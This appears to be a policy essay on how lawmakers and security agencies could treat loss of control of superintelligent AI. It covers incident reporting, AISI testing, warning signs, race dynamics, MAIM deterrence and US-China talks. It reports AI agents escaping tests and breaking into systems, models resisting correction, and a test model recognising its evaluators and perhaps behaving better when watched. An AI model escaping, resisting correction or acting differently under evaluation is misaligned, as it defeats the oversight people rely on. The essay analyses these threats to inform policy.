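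Congress has told the Pentagon to work out policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must consider how such systems might develop, what adversaries are doing, and how people could keep the ability to override them. It must report to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027.

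This is about as close as a legislature has come to ordering a military to think about superintelligence, and it happened before the incidents of 2026. But it requires only meetings and a report. No known public record shows how often the committee has met or what it has concluded, so it may have done serious work in secret, or very little. Members of the armed services committees could find out by asking, and the report is due four weeks after Democrats take over those committees.

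If the Pentagon took loss of control seriously as a threat, it would run exercises to prepare for it. In one, for instance, commanders might have to decide whether to disconnect a system they depended on while it gave them plausible reasons not to. Congress can require such an exercise in the next defence act and ask for a classified account of how it went. Officers tend to remember exercises they lose, and this one would cost little compared with almost anything else in the bill.

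### Evidence that would change the ranking

Repeated incidents in ordinary use would be the most persuasive evidence. So far the serious break-ins have begun in tests, and a sceptical analyst can blame careless test design. Several cases, at different companies, in which a product on sale pursued a goal nobody had given it and then resisted correction would be much harder to dismiss. Analysts could also use repeated incidents to estimate how often this happens and whether it is getting worse.

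Agencies will see a pattern only if somebody reports the cases. The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, mainly by the organisations attacked, such as energy suppliers, hospitals and data centres. Legislators could also require AI developers to report incidents caused by their own models, including escapes during tests and near misses. Aviation regulators have long known that near misses are more common than crashes and offer many of the same lessons.

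Agencies would also want measurements that don't come from anyone selling AI or campaigning against it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides these, but its tests of whether models can copy themselves or do AI research are simplified, and models are getting better at working out where they are. In one experiment, AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide whose it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. A model that knows it is in a government test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Having AISI and its American counterpart run the same tests separately would make the findings more credible, and American legislators can fund this directly. They could also require the testers to send their results to the people who write the threat assessment.

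Access to company data would probably matter more than either. The earliest signs of trouble are likely to appear in systems that companies use internally, months before release. An outside tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks can't see how much of the company's research the model did, how often staff overruled it, or what it did when they weren't looking. Companies can also refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did with AISI. On the day of McCallum's speech, an OpenAI witness told MPs that more incidents might come to light. Congress can subpoena records and could pass a law placing inspectors inside companies. Parliament can't impose this on offices in San Francisco, but it could make access a condition of doing business in Britain, as Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested to ITPro. Ministers would worry that companies might withhold their best products from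 Britain instead.

Agencies need to agree on the last kind of evidence before it appears. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that clear proof of recursive self-improvement might become available only once it was "already under way". Cold War analysts faced a similar difficulty, because they could not have had proof of a Soviet attack until it began. They listed the preparations that would have to come first, such as moving forces and dispersing bombers, and watched for those. A list for AI might include a sharp fall in the time between generations of models, research that goes ahead without any person's approval, a model copying itself to outside computers, and safety tests that stop catching faults planted by staff. It should also include signs that the danger is receding, such as oversight methods that keep working on each stronger model, so that agencies can use the list to lower their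 estimate of the threat as well as raise it.

Such a list is useful only if governments decide in advance how they will respond to each sign on it. Otherwise they will repeat the same argument whenever a sign appears, with less time to settle it. British MPs can press the new Cabinet committee to publish its list, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can ask MI5's centre in private how it is tracking each sign.

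A section of the 2021 intelligence authorisation act requires the annual threat assessment, as ODNI states on the assessment's opening page. As an easier first step, Congress could amend that section to require a yearly judgement on loss of control, with a probability, a level of confidence, the main dissenting view and the state of each warning sign. The first judgement would probably be low-confidence, but someone in the agencies would at least have to explain what information would improve it.

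## Can the security label make matters worse?

Some people who fear superintelligence don't want governments to call it a national security threat. They worry that a government that accepts the label will race to build the technology first, or hand it to agencies that work in secret. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming also object, because they think doom warnings will discredit those who make them, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, and help the largest companies.

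### A warning can start a race

After physicists warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, the United States built its own. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work on the American bomb at Los Alamos continued as fast as before. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few missiles able to reach America, but the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

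In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission described AGI as matching human abilities, but also as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", so its goal included superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies top priority. Its report offered little evidence that China was running a similar race.

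Congress is not known to have funded such a programme, but the proposal fit the politics in Washington at the time. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, observed that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who heads Trump's AI task force, shows how easily the security label can support racing. He told CNBC that AI was a national security issue and that no American should think halting its development was a good strategy, according to *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. In The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), he says that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks", and that being first would help America deal with them. That is sensible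 if the risk is a Chinese cyberweapon, because the leader can study a dangerous ability before its rivals have it, but a lead helps with loss of control only if the leader uses it to slow down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show why hostility between rivals matters so much. In the model, teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much each team would hate to see another team win. At 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

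When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Suppose the lead is 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

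The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out treaties, inspections and the possibility that safer systems are also more useful. But both teams in the model fully understand the danger and still neglect safety. This is a problem for the usual reply to the race objection, that an uncontrollable superintelligence would benefit no one. The reply is correct, and legislators can grasp it, as Representative Jill Tokuda showed when she asked in the House about loss of control by any state, including America. But if they also believe that a superintelligence under Chinese control would be intolerable, they may decide to take the risk anyway.

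Campaigners can fairly add that Washington was racing China on AI before they arrived, so their warnings may make little difference to members who already favor racing. The warnings are more likely to create support for racing among people who had never thought of AI as powerful.

### Could states deter each other by sabotage?

Security thinking doesn't always lead to racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because it would provoke rivals, and proposes deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

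Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if China seemed close to superintelligence, America would have good reason to stop the project. China might control the system and gain an unbeatable advantage over America, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. China would have the same reason to stop an American project. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this response, none would make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

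*Superintelligence Strategy* also draws on arms control. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other, and the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. A similar agreement on AI might keep data centres open to inspection and exposed to attack.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats a regime of this kind as a possible default, cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work, US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But none of those targets was nearly as strong as China, and sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them.

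Critics mostly doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates after it. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Satellites can photograph data centres but can't detect better training methods. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes a similar complaint about red lines and questions whether the threats are credible. An American president might well hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over an intelligence estimate.

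Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centres became very hard to hack or infiltrate, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist whatever governments do, so the only choice is whether to adopt stabilising measures. They are probably right about the impulse, and that makes agreed red lines and inspections, which governments negotiate, the most valuable part of the plan. A legislator could support these measures without endorsing a threat to bomb data centres.

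MAIM also makes accidents more dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is easy to imagine an American company's AI agents escaping from a test and breaking into a Chinese data centre. Beijing might mistake this for the first stage of deliberate sabotage.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Officials who control secrets can use secrecy to hide their mistakes. In 1947 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about experiments on people be kept secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In some of those experiments, researchers had injected patients with plutonium. The order protected the commission from the American public, and a foreign enemy would have gained little from the documents.

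Secrecy can also hinder the legislators who are supposed to be in charge. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the programme, but those who objected couldn't tell the public what it was. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order about it in June 2013, and two years later Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection.

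AI already shows signs of the same problem. The National Security Agency's benchmark for frontier models is secret, so outsiders can't check it. In Britain, AISI publishes much of its research, but the experts it lends to MI5's new centre will contribute to assessments the public may never see. Yann LeCun, who fears centralised control of AI more than an AI takeover, would presumably dislike both arrangements.

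But frontier AI is already secretive. A company can keep quiet about how its models behaved in a failed test, and voters can't remove its board. Security agencies might reveal some of this information, at least to a committee with clearance. Some secrets are also worth keeping, such as instructions for making a pathogen or the files that would let someone copy a powerful model.

The scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945 accepted that the bomb was a security matter and still got a civilian commission to run atomic energy. But the congressional committee that oversaw the commission worked largely in secret and became one of nuclear power's main supporters. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A select committee on AI could also become secretive and supportive of the technology it oversees. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring testers to publish their results with only the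 dangerous details removed, and by leaving some oversight to committees that don't depend on the intelligence agencies.

### Warnings that don't come true

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a series of predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived all of them so far. This is a reason to be cautious about such predictions, but a weaker one than it looks, because people reduced some of these dangers in response to warnings. People can also only look back on predictions of extinction that failed, since nobody would survive one that came true.

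The more practical question is whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. The evidence from weather forecasting is mixed:

- Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12–29%.
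- Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricane evacuation orders in the summer of 1996. They report in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left.
- Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing did.

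The tornado study measured real deaths, but the places it compared may have differed in other ways. The salt experiment controlled for such differences, but its participants faced no real consequences.

For legislators, the invasion of Iraq is a closer case. The British government persuaded MPs to support war in 2003 partly by warning of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. In August 2013, after a chemical attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus, MPs voted 285 to 272 against a government motion on military action in Syria. During the debate, the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. MPs had other reasons to vote no, including doubts about what bombing would achieve, but the false alarm ten years earlier had made the government's case harder to believe, even though chemical weapons had been used this time.

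Warnings about AI have already gone through one cycle of alarm and lost interest. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes how people then simply moved on. By September 2026, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action, so the earlier loss of interest hadn't stopped them from responding to new evidence. Still, the senior Democrat who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning that month had heard similar ones before.

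Advocates can protect their credibility by giving probabilities and saying what evidence would make them less worried. AISI's letter to Andy Burnham admitted deep uncertainty, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't discredit it. Coxon's warning is riskier because it gave a date. He said only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but few voters will remember that qualification in 2030.

### Present harms and large companies

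In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he will worry about how to fence in a Tyrannosaurus once somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs, and that there are real problems to deal with in the meantime. He argues in another essay that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but that AI companies' obsession with it can still do real harm. Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything much beyond simple demonstrations, but frontier models now write much of the code at the companies that make them.

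His worry about attention is harder to dismiss. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about an AI catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about present harms. But reading a headline takes little time, while a committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same morning for one on faulty facial recognition. Still, incident reports and outside audits would reveal ordinary failures as well as signs of lost control. A ban on superintelligence would do much less for someone denied benefits by a faulty algorithm.

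TVW reports that some sceptics also argue that doomsday talk could lead to rules that favour technology giants over smaller competitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the EU's data protection law favoured large technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of outside suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

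Lawmakers can limit this problem by exempting small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only the largest developers. Exempting small companies from a ban on dangerous abilities is harder, because they could develop those abilities too. The biggest AI companies also disagree about what would benefit them. People who run them funded both sides of the midterm fight over regulation.

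### When a shared danger led to restraint

The nuclear arms race shows that rivals can limit a weapon they both fear, but the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to agree on their first treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control and inspect dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once that system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

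The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, mainly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. Later treaties limited missiles and warheads, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. The two governments remained enemies for most of that time, but both had come to fear nuclear war, and they started with measures each could check for itself.

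The American and Chinese governments have also begun with a communications link. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent had also called company leaders' warnings about extinction alarmist, so politicians can apparently see a reason to talk without accepting the full argument about superintelligence.

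In November he told an audience in Washington that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

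The race continued regardless. Four days after the September agreement, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

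The US-China incident channel depends on company reports that only domestic law can reliably secure. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The American bills that would create this requirement hadn't passed by early December. Representative Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill may therefore do more for international restraint than many proposals that mention China. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and a working channel would help each government tell the other which had occurred.

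Britain's plan is broader but has less backing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham was already presenting Britain as an "honest broker" in September. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he set out four safeguards: people would be able to spot problems with AI systems and intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI would benefit the public. The first three deal directly with loss of control and don't refer to an enemy.

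The G20 works by consensus, though, and its agreements don't bind its members. The Associated Press reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. He could block the compact or agree only to a vague version. Still, Burnham responded to a warning about loss of control by seeking an agreement with rivals, which is some evidence that security warnings don't have to start a race.

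### Which words carry which risk

One experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), has compared messages about an AI race with messages about shared danger. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. They randomly chose some to read an article in which a security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead, and others to read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could cause a catastrophic war or an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said how far they agreed with spending more on military AI, and with cooperating with China even if that somewhat reduced America's lead.

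In one experiment, people on average mildly favoured both military spending and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Those who had read a warning about war supported cooperation significantly more than military spending. The warning didn't cover loss of control, and the participants were members of the public. No known experiment has put the same choice to members of Congress or Parliament. Still, the results suggest that messages about a race and messages about danger aren't interchangeable, and that many people will support both racing and cooperation unless someone makes them choose.

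| What the legislator hears | Likely response | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world | Build it first | A race, and possibly sabotage |
| AI is a national security issue | Act on whichever threat already seemed most serious | Secrecy, and measures that ignore loss of control |
| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | Alarm, then disbelief if 2030 passes quietly | Lost credibility |
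| Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, whoever builds it | Seek limits that bind rivals too | Doubt, because there is no enemy or date |

The last wording fits the evidence best and gives legislators the least reason to race. It's also the hardest to win support with, since named adversaries and deadlines did much to make warnings about nuclear weapons persuasive. Campaigners are therefore tempted to borrow from the other three. Alex Sobel's comparison of superintelligence to a nuclear strike conveys the scale of the danger, but also suggests a weapon a state might want to own. ControlAI's statement is safer because it says that superintelligence would compromise "national and global security" and gives no date. A briefer who uses that sentence should explain "global" before the legislator asks which country is ahead.
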